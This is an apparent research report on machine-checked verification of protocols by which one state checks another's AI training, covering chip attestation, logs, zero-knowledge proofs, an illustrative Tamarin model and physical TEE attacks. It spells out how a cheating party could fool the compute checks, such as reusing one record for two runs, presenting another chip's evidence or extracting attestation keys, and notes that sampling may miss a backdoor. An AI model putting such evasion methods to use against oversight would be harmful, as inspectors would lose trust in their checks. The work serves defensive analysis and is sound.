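The first line includes conditions on the whole arrangement, including that the attacker can read what the client sends. Where one long-lived key serves as both the credential and the attested secret, stealing that key is enough for the second line. TLSLatch separates the two and makes the attested secret last for only one connection. Gu and colleagues argue for this with pen-and-paper propositions. The first line is more worrying for inspectors, because the declaring state holds valid credentials and thousands of accepted chips. Binding can't help if the approved software lets the owner read or replace the data.

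In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to check their protocol, which attests both a TEE and the ordinary application that calls it. The proof assumes that the operating system's kernel and the program that collects the attestation evidence stay intact after start-up, but a state that owns the machine could attack both.

### Attestation inside the processor

Studies of attested TLS assume that the processor produces trustworthy evidence. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) checked that step in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, using Tamarin to model AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines from their host. Their model covers attestation, key derivation, memory page swapping and the migration of running virtual machines.

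Researchers found that messages between a protected machine and AMD's security firmware don't identify the platform they belong to. A malicious host can exploit this in several ways, some of which undermine the integrity of attestation reports. They proposed small changes that would let outsiders detect when a protected machine has moved to a vulnerable platform. The weakness matters for AI verification because the declaring state would be the host.

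In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA and Intel TDX*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2024) used ProVerif to check the corresponding technologies from Intel and Arm. Their model includes how the platform receives its keys and starts up. When they added start-up, claims about integrity, freshness and secrecy failed for the set of components that Intel said users had to trust. A model of the attestation exchange alone wouldn't have revealed this. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li and colleagues (2022) checked Arm's technology at a lower level, using the proof assistant Coq to verify a prototype of the firmware.

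Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) took the computational approach in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*. They showed that forging attestation evidence would require forging a digital signature, and checked the proof in SSProve. The proof is similar to one step of the argument for version B, but it doesn't cover the connection that carries the evidence or the hardware that protects the key.

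All these studies are about central processors, but most AI training runs on graphics processors and similar chips. The closest result for those chips is the SPDM proof, which covers a standard that a chip might use, not any particular chip.

### Commitments and public logs

A commitment must conceal the data (hiding) and prevent it from being changed later (binding). Provers handle both properties well. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (Metere and Dong, 2017) verifies them for the widely used Pedersen commitment in EasyCrypt. *Formalising Σ-protocols and Commitment Schemes using CryptHOL* (Butler, Lochbihler and colleagues, 2021) does the same in the proof assistant Isabelle. A design that commits to its data with an ordinary hash would need a different proof.

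Logs are harder to check because they grow. Public logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top. The operator can then give a short proof that an entry is in the log, or that today's log extends yesterday's. Browsers rely on such logs to detect wrongly issued certificates. *Automatic Verification of Transparency Protocols* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) presents a way to check protocols that use these logs with ProVerif.

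These proofs help only if all readers see the same top hash. An operator who shows the inspecting state one history and everyone else another can give valid proofs for both, so the example design also needs a way for readers to compare the top hashes they have seen. Neither a commitment nor a log shows that the declaring state entered the right data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the trusted machine that re-runs training segments. The declaring state could use one to show that it had computed a segment correctly without revealing the data or the model. The inspectors would then depend on the proof system's soundness, meaning that nobody can produce a convincing proof of a false statement except with negligible probability.

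EasyCrypt has been the main tool for the classical systems. In *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) verified a general construction based on secure computation among several parties, and an implementation of it. In *Zero-Knowledge in EasyCrypt*, Firsov and Unruh (2023) covered older textbook protocols such as Schnorr's. Their proofs rewind the attacker, which CryptoVerif can't do.

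Proofs about large computations usually use newer systems called SNARKs, whose proofs are short and quick to check. *Formalizing Soundness Proofs of Linear PCP SNARKs* (Bailey and Miller, 2024) verifies the soundness of several SNARKs, including the popular Groth16, in the proof assistant Lean. It covers the algebraic core of these systems. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) uses Isabelle to verify sumcheck, a building block of many other SNARKs. ArkLib, an open project in Lean, is meant to cover a wider range of modern systems, but much of it was unfinished in 2025.

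None of these results is about a neural network. Someone would also have to translate the training step into the equations that such a proof system works with. If the translation leaves out a condition, the declaring state could prove a false claim about its training even though the proof system is sound.

### A complete AI audit

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) come closest to joining these parts for AI, in *Attestable Audits*. They run a safety benchmark on a model inside a TEE, without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the test questions. Attestation lets others confirm which model and benchmark produced the result. They tested a prototype on a small open model but don't appear to have published a machine-checked proof of the protocol. The system also audits a finished model, while the example design has to verify how a model was trained.

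The remaining parts of the example design are the random choice of segments, their re-execution and the verdict. No one seems to have done a machine-checked analysis of these parts as a protocol.

| Part | Tool | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from AMD processors | Tamarin | Weakness: messages don't identify the platform | Physical attacks; AI chips |
| Evidence from Intel and Arm processors | ProVerif; Coq for Arm firmware | Some claims fail for Intel once start-up is included | Physical attacks; AI chips |
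| Evidence from hardware components (SPDM) | Tamarin | Authentication proved after a fix | No computational proof; particular chips |
| Unforgeability of evidence | SSProve | Reduced to signature security | Connection and key storage |
| Evidence in or before the TLS handshake | ProVerif | Diversion in two protocols; relay attacks on seven bindings | The newest binding has no published proof |
| Evidence after the TLS handshake | ProVerif, in progress | Recommended by the finders | No complete published proof as of April 2026 |
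| Commitments | EasyCrypt, Isabelle | Hiding and binding proved for Pedersen's scheme | Whether the data is right |
| Public log | ProVerif | Method for protocols that use hash trees | Readers must compare their views |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | EasyCrypt, Lean, Isabelle | Soundness of several systems and building blocks | Translation of AI training |
| Random re-execution and verdict | None known | None | The whole protocol |
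| AI audit in a TEE (*Attestable Audits*) | None known | Working prototype | Machine-checked proof; training |

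## How would a whole AI verification design be modelled and checked?

A prover needs exact claims, a defined attacker, and a rule for every step, so it can't check the example design from a prose description. The model below supplies these in Tamarin's style. It is an illustration that nobody has run in a tool, so its attack traces and results come from working through the rules by hand.

### Writing the claims

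Suppose the inspecting state divides time into periods and expects one record from each chip in each period. A record *r* is a commitment to the checkpoint the chip started from, the data it trained on and the checkpoint it ended with. The label Accepted(*c*, *t*, *u*, *r*) means the inspecting state has accepted *r* from chip *c* for period *t*, as part of declared training run *u*.

```
lemma origin:
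  "All c t u r #i. Accepted(c, t, u, r) @ #i
     ==> (Ex #j. Produced(c, t, r) @ #j & #j < #i)"
```

lemma once:
  "All c t u1 u2 r1 r2 #i #j.
     Accepted(c, t, u1, r1) @ #i & Accepted(c, t, u2, r2) @ #j
     ==> #i = #j"

lemma real_step:
  "All c t u r #i. Accepted(c, t, u, r) @ #i
     ==> (Ex #j. Computed(r) @ #j & #j < #i)"

lemma secrecy:
  "All x #i. Private(x) @ #i ==> not (Ex #j. K(x) @ #j)"
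```

The first lemma, a form of agreement, is that if the inspecting state accepts a record from a chip for some period, then that chip produced it for that period.

The second lemma rules out a second acceptance for the same chip and period by requiring any two such acceptances to be the same event. If it only required *r1* = *r2*, the inspecting state could accept the same record twice without violating it. The formula that Tudorache and colleagues give for non-equivocation has this weakness, since it only requires any two messages that are valid under one key to be equal. They leave remote attestation and protection against double spending out of their collection of templates because they regard both as specific to particular protocols, so someone who models AI verification has to write these claims from scratch.

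The first two lemmas don't mention re-running, and both would still hold if an analyst deleted that part of the design. This suggests that a claim is missing. The third lemma adds that claim by requiring that some honest device carried out the training step that the record describes.

The last lemma protects the declaring state. The label Private marks its weights and data, and K(*x*) means that the attacker knows *x*.

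### Choosing the attackers

Each state needs protection from the other, so there are two models with mostly the same rules. For the first three lemmas, the inspecting state is honest and the declaring state is the attacker. The attacker controls the network and the host software that feeds the chips, and it has the declaring state's key for signing log entries from the start. The inspecting state therefore can't treat a signature as proof that a log entry is true, though the signature could later show who made the entry.

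An attacker who controls only the network would be too weak for this model, because the declaring state would still be honest. It would sign only true log entries, so `origin` would hold even for the flawed rules below.

For `secrecy`, the inspecting state is the attacker. It controls the network and its own servers, while the declaring state, its chips and the trusted re-run machine are honest.

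Some recent proposals make similar choices. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a game in which an untrusted training program and an untrusted prover program (a program that produces evidence about the training) may work together to deceive a verifier. The game also gives the verifier the full initial state of the training. A declaring state might refuse to share this if the training starts from an existing model rather than from random weights.

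### Writing the rules

Two set-up rules, not shown, give each chip a serial number *c* and a signing key, and create the declaring state's key. The first version of the main rules is:

```
rule Open_slot:
  [ !Listed(c, pkc), Fr(~t) ]
  -->
  [ !Slot(c, ~t), Out(<c, ~t>) ]

rule Evidence:
  let r = h(<w, d, train(w, d), k>) in
  [ !Chip(c, sk), In(<t, w, d, k>) ]
  --[ Produced(c, t, r), Computed(r) ]->
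  [ Out(sign(<'evidence', t, r>, sk)) ]

rule Log_entry:
  let e = <'entry', c, t, u, r> in
  [ !Slot(c, t), !Declarer(pk(skD)), In(<e, sign(e, skD)>) ]
  -->
  [ Entry(c, t, u, r), !Logged(r) ]

rule Rerun:
  let r = h(<w, d, train(w, d), k>) in
  [ !Logged(r), In(<w, d, k>) ]
  --[ Computed(r) ]->
  [ !Match(r) ]

rule Accept:
  [ Entry(c, t, u, r), !Match(r), !Listed(any, pk(sk)),
    In(sign(<'evidence', t, r>, sk)) ]
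  --[ Accepted(c, t, u, r) ]->
  [ ]
```

`Open_slot` gives each chip a new random label *t* for each period, so a chip can't have signed the label before the period began. The label doesn't show that the chip finished before the period ended, so a real design would also need a deadline or a second label.

In `Evidence`, the host supplies a checkpoint *w* and data *d*. The function `train` stands for a whole segment of training and has no equations, so the model treats it as a black box that always gives the same result for the same inputs. The random value *k* stops inspectors from checking a guessed dataset against the hash.

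The trusted machine re-runs a record only if the declaring state has already logged it, so the state can't choose its data after learning which segments the inspectors picked. Tamarin can't represent probabilities, so the model re-runs every record. The chance that random re-runs catch a violation needs a separate calculation.

`Accept` receives the evidence over the network, but the log entry and the re-run result over links that the model assumes are secure. The result includes the name of the record it belongs to, because if the machine returned only "match", two simultaneous checks could get mixed up, as replies inside the 5G home network could.

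### Testing that the model can run

If `Evidence` signed the label before the record and `Accept` expected them in the opposite order, the inspecting state would never accept anything. Tamarin would then report that `origin`, `once` and `real_step` all hold, because each is a claim about accepted records. The next lemma guards against this by asking for a single trace in which acceptance happens:

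```
lemma can_run: exists-trace
  "Ex c t u r #i. Accepted(c, t, u, r) @ #i
     & not (Ex x #j. Lost(x) @ #j)"
```

The second line matters once the model has compromise rules, which mark the trace with the label Lost. Without that line, Tamarin could satisfy the lemma with a trace in which the attacker has taken over the inspectors' server and accepts a record himself, even if no honest run can finish.

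A complete run is easy to find by hand. The inspecting state opens a slot, the chip produces evidence, the declaring state logs the record, the trusted machine re-runs it, and the inspecting state accepts. A thorough modeller would write further tests, such as one checking that two chips can both have records accepted for the same run.

These tests can take more computing power than the security proofs. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to check a protocol in which protected hardware attests to operations on AI models, including training. They modelled four cases, which differ in how the hardware reads its data and whether the results are public. The simplest case needed 246 MiB of memory and about two seconds. Another needed 26,799 MiB and 89 seconds, which they attribute to a helper lemma that forces Tamarin to go through every rule.

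### Evidence from the wrong chip

The first version of the model runs, but `origin` fails. Suppose a site has two chips, *a* and *b*:

1. The inspecting state opens a slot for chip *a* with label *t*.
2. The host gives *t* to chip *b*, along with permitted data. Chip *b* trains on the data and signs the record.
3. The declaring state logs the record under chip *a*'s serial number. It sends the data to the trusted machine, which gets the same result.
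4. The inspecting state checks that a listed chip signed the evidence, and accepts the record for chip *a*.

Chip *a* never produced the record and may have spent the whole period on forbidden training. Chip *b* can sign its record again for its own slot, so both chips appear to have complied.

The mistake is the word `any` in `Accept`. The rule checks that the signing key belongs to a listed chip, but not that it belongs to the chip named in the log. This is the same kind of error as in the attested TLS protocols whose clients checked that they had reached genuine hardware but not whose hardware it was. The fix is for `Accept` to require `!Listed(c, pk(sk))`, with the same *c* as in the log entry. The chip should also sign its serial number, in case the real signature scheme allows one signature to be valid under two keys.

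Baker and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a cluster contains both compliant chips and malicious ones that exchange data without logging it. They suggest that compliant chips check the other chips' certificates, or that the main processor list the chips in its cluster in its own certificate. Both remedies also tie evidence to particular machines.

### One record for two runs

With this fix, `origin` holds but `once` still fails:

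1. Chip *a* trains on permitted data and signs a record for label *t*.
2. The declaring state logs the record twice, as part of run 1 and as part of run 2.
3. The inspecting state accepts both entries, using the same evidence and the same re-run result.

This matters because several proposals rely on compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could account for all its workloads and check that they add up to the capacity of its data centres, to show that it has not carried out a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has the capacity for 2,000 records per period, and the declaring state reports two runs of 1,000 records each but supports both with the same 1,000 records. The reported total matches the site's capacity, but half the chips have been free for other work.

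If the chip signs the name of the run, evidence for run 1 can't support run 2, but the host can still get evidence for both because it tells the chip which run a step belongs to. In a new trace, the host has chip *a* repeat the same step under the other name, and the chip signs again. The model doesn't specify how long a step takes, so both steps can happen within one period.

The log therefore has to accept only one entry for each slot. In Tamarin, this means removing the exclamation mark from `Slot`, so that it becomes a linear fact. The repaired rules are:

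```
rule Open_slot:
  [ !Listed(c, pkc), Fr(~t) ]
  -->
  [ Slot(c, ~t), Out(<c, ~t>) ]

rule Evidence:
  let r = h(<w, d, train(w, d), k>) in
  [ !Chip(c, sk), In(<t, u, w, d, k>) ]
  --[ Produced(c, t, u, r), Computed(r) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<'evidence', c, t, u, r>, sk)) ]

rule Log_entry:
  let e = <'entry', c, t, u, r> in
  [ Slot(c, t), !Declarer(pk(skD)), In(<e, sign(e, skD)>) ]
  -->
  [ Entry(c, t, u, r), !Logged(r) ]

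rule Accept:
  [ Entry(c, t, u, r), !Match(r), !Listed(c, pk(sk)),
    In(sign(<'evidence', c, t, u, r>, sk)) ]
  --[ Accepted(c, t, u, r) ]->
  [ ]
```

Signing the run's name is still worthwhile, because otherwise the declaring state could wait until the end of the period to decide which run each record should support. The `origin` lemma should now also mention *u*.

`once` holds because each acceptance uses up an entry, each entry uses up a slot, and each label belongs to exactly one slot, so there can't be two acceptances for the same chip and label. In a real system, the log's database has to guarantee that each slot is used only once. If two servers looked up a slot at the same moment and both found it free, the attack would work again.

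### What the lemmas leave out

Two other attacks on the repaired design don't violate any of the lemmas. In the first, the declaring state uses a chip for forbidden training and never submits a record of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could securely count the certificates it has produced. The inspecting state would request the count with a new nonce, and a missing certificate would make the count differ from the number of accepted records. To model this, a modeller would add a counter to each chip and a lemma requiring the two numbers to match.

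The second attack joins segments of different training runs and presents them as one run. Each segment re-runs correctly, and the only discrepancies are at the joins. Baker and colleagues note that random checks are unlikely to hit these rare joins, so inspectors should apply a test that takes little compute to all of them. In the model, each record could contain separate commitments to its first and last checkpoints. `Accept` would then compare the commitment to one record's last checkpoint with the commitment to the next record's first, which requires no re-running. The commitments would have to use the same random value across records, or equal checkpoints would look different.

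### Switching compromise rules on and off

The repaired rules assume that nobody has stolen a chip's key or broken into the re-run machine. Compromise rules show how much depends on such assumptions. The example has five components that could fail:

- **Chip key.** The attacker learns the signing key of the chip in question.
- **Channel.** The attacker learns the keys that protect data on its way to the re-run machine.
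- **Log.** The attacker can add entries without using up a slot.
- **Re-run machine.** The attacker can read its data and fake its results.
- **Verdict machine.** The attacker can mark any record as accepted.

Each component is either intact or lost, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The table lists the smallest losses that break each claim.

| Claim | Attacker | Smallest losses that break it | Combinations that break it |
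|---|---|---|---|
| `origin` | Declaring state | Chip key; or verdict machine | 24 of 32 |
| `once` | Declaring state | Log; or verdict machine | 24 of 32 |
| `real_step` | Declaring state | Verdict machine; or chip key and re-run machine together | 20 of 32 |
| `secrecy` | Inspecting state | Channel; or re-run machine | 24 of 32 |

All four claims hold only if nothing is lost. But losing the channel doesn't affect the first three, because the declaring state already controls the network, and losing the verdict machine doesn't affect secrecy, because the inspecting state runs it anyway.

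The design has a backup only for `real_step`. If the attacker has a chip's key, the trusted machine still checks that the record describes a real training step by re-running the work. If the attacker has taken over the trusted machine instead, the chip's evidence still shows that the step was real. Re-running can't show which chip did the work, so it doesn't help with `origin`.

The re-run machine also creates a risk for the declaring state, which has to trust it completely because it has access to that state's weights and data. The machine helps the inspecting state only when a chip key is lost, so the two states could disagree about whether to include it, even if both accept the model.

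Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, give a general method for finding the fewest assumptions that a claim needs. For each attack, they list the assumptions that would each stop it on their own. They discard any attack whose list contains all of another attack's list, because any assumption that stops the second attack also stops the first. A set of assumptions is sufficient if it includes at least one from every remaining list, and they look for the smallest such sets.

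Their worked example is like version B of the attestation protocol, with the two parties' names in place of the software record. They consider three assumptions: the challenger's signing key is secret, the other party's signing key is secret, and the nonce is new. The challenger needs only the last two.

For `real_step`, the method gives two answers. The inspecting state can trust the verdict machine and either the chip key or the re-run machine. Mittal and Thakkar prove that the answer is unique exactly when each remaining attack has only one assumption that stops it. Here, one attack needs both the chip key and the re-run machine, so trusting either one stops it.

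Their method also needs fewer checks than testing every combination, which would take 128 checks for four claims and 32 combinations. A compromise rule only gives the attacker more moves, so if a claim fails when the chip key is compromised, it also fails when both the chip key and the log are compromised. Likewise, a proof that a claim holds with three components compromised also covers the compromise of any one of them. If the prover always returns minimal attacks, the method needs one check for each minimal attack and one for each smallest sufficient set, which comes to 13 checks in the example. They tested it on 18 claims about ten protocols, using CPSA and another prover that searches only a limited number of sessions. Nobody has applied it to a model with as much changing state as this one.

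"Lost" is also a crude description. *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (Figge, Knuplesch and colleagues, 2026) studies partly compromised networks inside cars and lets the attacker have read access, write access, both or neither for each component. Five components give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the paper presents an algorithm to reduce how many have to be tested. The type of access would matter for AI chips, because someone who can read a chip's memory can see the weights, whereas under the rule above the attacker gets only the signing key. A declaring state that buys chips from a rival's manufacturers would want the model to include an attacker who can read the memory.

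Analysts can also include timing in the conditions. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (2022), a study of contact-tracing apps, describes each attack that Tamarin finds by the exact compromises it needs. For example, an attack may need one compromised phone that was near the victim's phone at the critical time. An operator can then consider whether this is possible in practice. For `origin`, the corresponding condition is that the declaring state had the key of chip *c* before the inspecting state accepted the record. Stealing other chips' keys, or stealing this one later, doesn't help.

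### Handing the cryptography to a computational prover

The Tamarin model assumes perfect hashes and signatures, and a computational proof would replace these assumptions with probabilities.

Suppose the declaring state could find two datasets that give the same record *r*. A chip could train on the forbidden dataset, and the declaring state could then show the permitted one to the trusted machine. The inspecting state therefore wants a bound on the probability that it accepts a record although the chip and the machine used different data. With the same notation as for version B, and with labels of *n* random bits, the bound is:

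```
Pr[chip and machine used different data]
    ≤  q(q−1)/2^(n+1)  +  N · Adv(forging one signature)  +  Adv(finding a collision)
```

The first two terms cover repeated labels and forged evidence, as before. The third is the probability of finding two inputs with the same hash. If a zero-knowledge proof replaced the re-run machine, the argument would rely on that proof instead and need another term for the probability of proving a false statement.

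CryptoVerif suits the signatures and labels, and EasyCrypt suits the commitments. EasyCrypt could also show that the commitments hide the weights and data, which `secrecy` requires. The rule that a slot can be used only once involves no cryptography beyond the labels, so it can stay in Tamarin. Somebody would still have to check by hand that the separate results fit together.

Chantasantitam and colleagues divided their proof in a similar way. Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so their hardware reads data from an untrusted disk in random order and computes a hash that doesn't depend on the order. They include each item's position in the hash so that the host can't swap items unnoticed. Their Tamarin model has a restriction that relies on this hash being secure. They justify the restriction on paper by showing that anyone who could substitute data could also find a collision.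 Neither CryptoVerif nor EasyCrypt has checked that argument.

### How precise are the published proposals?

Writing even this small model requires deciding exactly what each message contains and what each machine remembers. The published proposals for AI verification mostly leave these decisions open.

Baker and colleagues come closer than the other broad surveys. They describe signed certificates, nonces and counters, and discuss several ways to cheat. But they offer options for many steps, such as three ways to check a declared workload and four ways to detect hidden ones, which designers may combine. They call their protocol for monitoring data between chips "a sketch of a potential protocol", and they describe one of its steps, checking that the monitored data matches the declared program, as an unsolved problem. A modeller could take claims and attacks from their report but would have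 to invent the messages.

Scher and Thiergart explain what each mechanism should achieve and how much development it needs. Their registry of chip activities is meant to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This claim would be useful to formalise, but they don't specify what a registry entry contains or who signs it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes certificates by their purpose, such as measuring how much computation a training run used.

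In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. One of these is on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs. Ansari describes a version in which small blocks on the chip check signed licences, using stored public keys and random nonces. This description is almost detailed enough to model the licence check, but the check only limits how much a chip can compute and doesn't verify what it computed. Another version is supposed to prevent double-counting, but Ansari doesn't give the details a prover would need to test this.

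Narrower designs are more precise. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) list six security goals and two kinds of attacker in *Attestable Audits*, and give their protocols in pseudocode. They acknowledge that the protocols omit details such as replay protection and key replacement. A modeller could start from the pseudocode, but a claim like `once` would depend on the omitted details.

| Proposal | Messages | Claims | Formal model |
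|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Described in prose, with several options | In prose | None known |
| Scher and Thiergart | Described by purpose | In prose | None known |
| Ansari | Described by purpose, with some hardware details | In prose | None known |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Pseudocode, without replay protection | Six named goals | None known |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Specified step by step | Formal lemmas | Tamarin |

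Of these, only the protocol by Chantasantitam and colleagues is clearly precise enough to model, and they have already modelled it. The evidence covers the operation, a challenge, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. Tamarin proved their goals in all four cases, including that accepted evidence comes from the right signing component and that the reported output results from the stated operation on the stated input.

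However, their model would not have revealed either attack on the example design. In the printed rules, the verifier can accept evidence only by using up a fact that the honest signer creates along with the signature. This fact already guarantees that an honest component signed the evidence, so the lemma about the evidence's origin only weakly tests the signature check. The fact also stops the verifier from accepting a copy unless the hardware has signed the same request again, although in reality anyone can copy the file. The hardware can sign the same request twice because nothing in the request has to be new, but no lemma forbids a second acceptance. The printed rules also never give the attacker a key. To adapt the model for AI verification, an analyst should let the verifier rely only on messages from the network and then add compromise rules.

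No one seems to have published a formal model of a complete AI verification design, including the evidence, the log, the re-running and the verdict. Anyone modelling the current proposals would have to supply most of the message formats, so an attack found by Tamarin might exploit a flaw in the modeller's additions rather than in the proposal.

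## What can these tools not model?

An AI verification design could pass every check in Tamarin and still miss a violation, even if a published proposal specified every message. Some limits would remain however much provers improved, such as a model's inability to establish how many chips a country owns, and an inspecting state has to cover these by other means. Further research could reduce others, such as the current limit on how much code researchers can link to a model.

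### Facts outside the protocol

In Tamarin, the attacker can apply any public function to what he knows. This includes `train`, so the attacker in the example model already has unlimited hidden computing power. A lemma stating that all training appears in an accepted record would fail almost at once. Changing the protocol's messages wouldn't fix this, because hidden training doesn't send any. The analyst could make `train` private, so that only the rules for listed chips can use it, but this would assume that the declaring state has no other AI chips. Tamarin can't check that assumption even in principle, because only evidence from the physical world can support it.

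Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, but it learned the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities.

Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden AI data centres as a separate task from verifying declared work. They suggest using whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. States could start on these with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Ansari mentions that infrared imaging could reveal a data centre by its heat.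 However, inspectors can't tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

A declared run may also comply with the agreed rule and still defeat its purpose. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that developers report their own totals and might stay below the threshold by splitting the work across reporting boundaries or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The computing power used for the largest models has also doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers a different set of models. A prover can check that a design enforces a threshold, but not that the threshold is the right one. Baker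 and colleagues leave that question to a separate analysis. The parties could reduce the problem by reviewing the threshold regularly and counting related runs together.

### Physical attacks

In autumn 2025, two attacks showed how cheaply someone with physical access can defeat secure hardware. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first. Academic researchers with access to the server used less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics to extract the key that Intel's SGX, a type of TEE, uses for attestation.

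About a month later, some of the same researchers extended the attack to newer Intel and AMD servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that the equipment again cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put a similar set-up at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status and could then sign evidence for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running workloads outside a TEE, by presenting genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own.

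These weaknesses remain unfixed. In its 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail*, Intel maintained its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

A protocol model contains no circuits, so an analyst can represent these attacks only by adding a rule like `Leak_key` that gives the attacker the key. The prover can't show how likely an attacker is to get the key, or whether getting it costs $1,000 or $170,000. The same Tamarin model would have been just as correct before and after the 2025 attacks, but the attacks made it much harder to justify leaving out that rule.

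The rule is still useful because it can reveal consequences that designers haven't considered. If nothing ties a graphics chip's evidence to a particular processor, a model in which the attacker gets the processor's key should produce a trace where the attacker uses graphics chip evidence from another machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their model, including swapping graphics chips, so their proof doesn't address this attack.

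The failure to model side channels is partly a limit of practice, because tools exist that check whether code resists digital side channels such as timing. Barbosa and colleagues survey these tools. But these checks also assume a particular attacker. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor even though the signing code was written to run in constant time.

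Cloud customers have responded to the attacks by checking where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept only hardware in trusted data centres, or only specific processors in places known to be secure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company builds on such hardware, argues that attestation also needs a signed statement about who controls the machine and whether it is protected from tampering. The post reports that Intel has published a format for a machine's operator to sign a statement of custody.

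An inspecting state suspects the operator, so its own inspectors could seal the machine and then sign the statement instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several kinds of enclosure that could serve as the seal. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one disables the chip when opened. The device can also derive a secret key from a physical feature of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key.

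Scher and Thiergart give a medium feasibility rating to chips that destroy their own capabilities when someone tampers with them, and estimate one to five years of development. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI verification, as it is for the IAEA. This seems reasonable for `origin`, since inspectors who find a broken seal can discard the evidence from that chip. It doesn't work as well for `secrecy`, because the declaring state can't recover weights that somebody has already copied from the re-run machine. That machine probably needs an enclosure that responds to tampering immediately.

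### Re-running within a tolerance

Two honest re-runs of the same training segment may give slightly different weights, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. In tests of AI outputs rather than training, *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results on the same type of NVIDIA chip and no matches between two generations, the A100 and the H100.

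The `Rerun` rule in the example model ignores small numerical differences between honest runs. It recomputes the hash *r*, and a difference in the last digit of one weight would change the hash completely, so the real machine would reject honest work. A design that tolerates small differences has to open the commitment and compare the weights themselves.

Tamarin's equations don't suit comparisons within a tolerance. If *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*, but two values that are each close to a third may not be close to each other. A cheater might therefore stay within the tolerance in every segment and still exceed it over the whole run. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that tolerances chosen because the differences seem small enough have no formal guarantee, and that a malicious provider might exploit them.

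*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of a check with a tolerance. The verifier trains a reference model, re-runs parts of that training to see how much honest results vary, and sets the tolerance accordingly. It then re-runs random segments of the submitted training and compares other statistics with those of the reference run. The complete check wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. That would hardly be practical for inspectors checking a frontier model. *SciCheck* also states that neither part of its method is a formal proof system.

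The tolerance is a practical limit, because engineers can make training exactly repeatable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can reproduce any step bit for bit, even on a different make of chip. Their software always performs additions in the same order and computes each random number from its position in the sequence. This slows training, and the declaring state would have to use the software from the start. Hawkeye instead reproduces a graphics chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. It leaves the chip's software unchanged, but the verifier has to know which type of chip did the work. If either method works at the scale of a frontier run, the exact matching in `Rerun` becomes a fair description.

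### Catching a violation by chance

Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments, of which 50 are illicit, and the inspectors draw 100 independently at random. Each draw misses the illicit segments with probability 0.995. If a re-run always exposes an illicit segment, the chance of catching at least one is:

```
1 − 0.995^100  ≈  1 − 0.606  ≈  39%
```

The declaring state would therefore escape detection about 61% of the time. A forgery bound near 2^−128 is negligible by comparison, so a stronger signature scheme would change the result only around the 39th decimal place. Another 100 draws would raise the chance of detection from about 39% to 63%.

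| Segments drawn | Chance of detection, 50 illicit segments | Chance of detection, 1 illicit segment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 1% |
| 598 | 95% | 6% |
| 919 | 99% | 9% |

The last column matters because some violations are small. Donaghy and colleagues warn that sampling may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model, because a few data points can be enough to create one. They propose that many independent auditors check different steps until together they have covered the whole run. Rival states would find this difficult if only one trusted machine may see the data.

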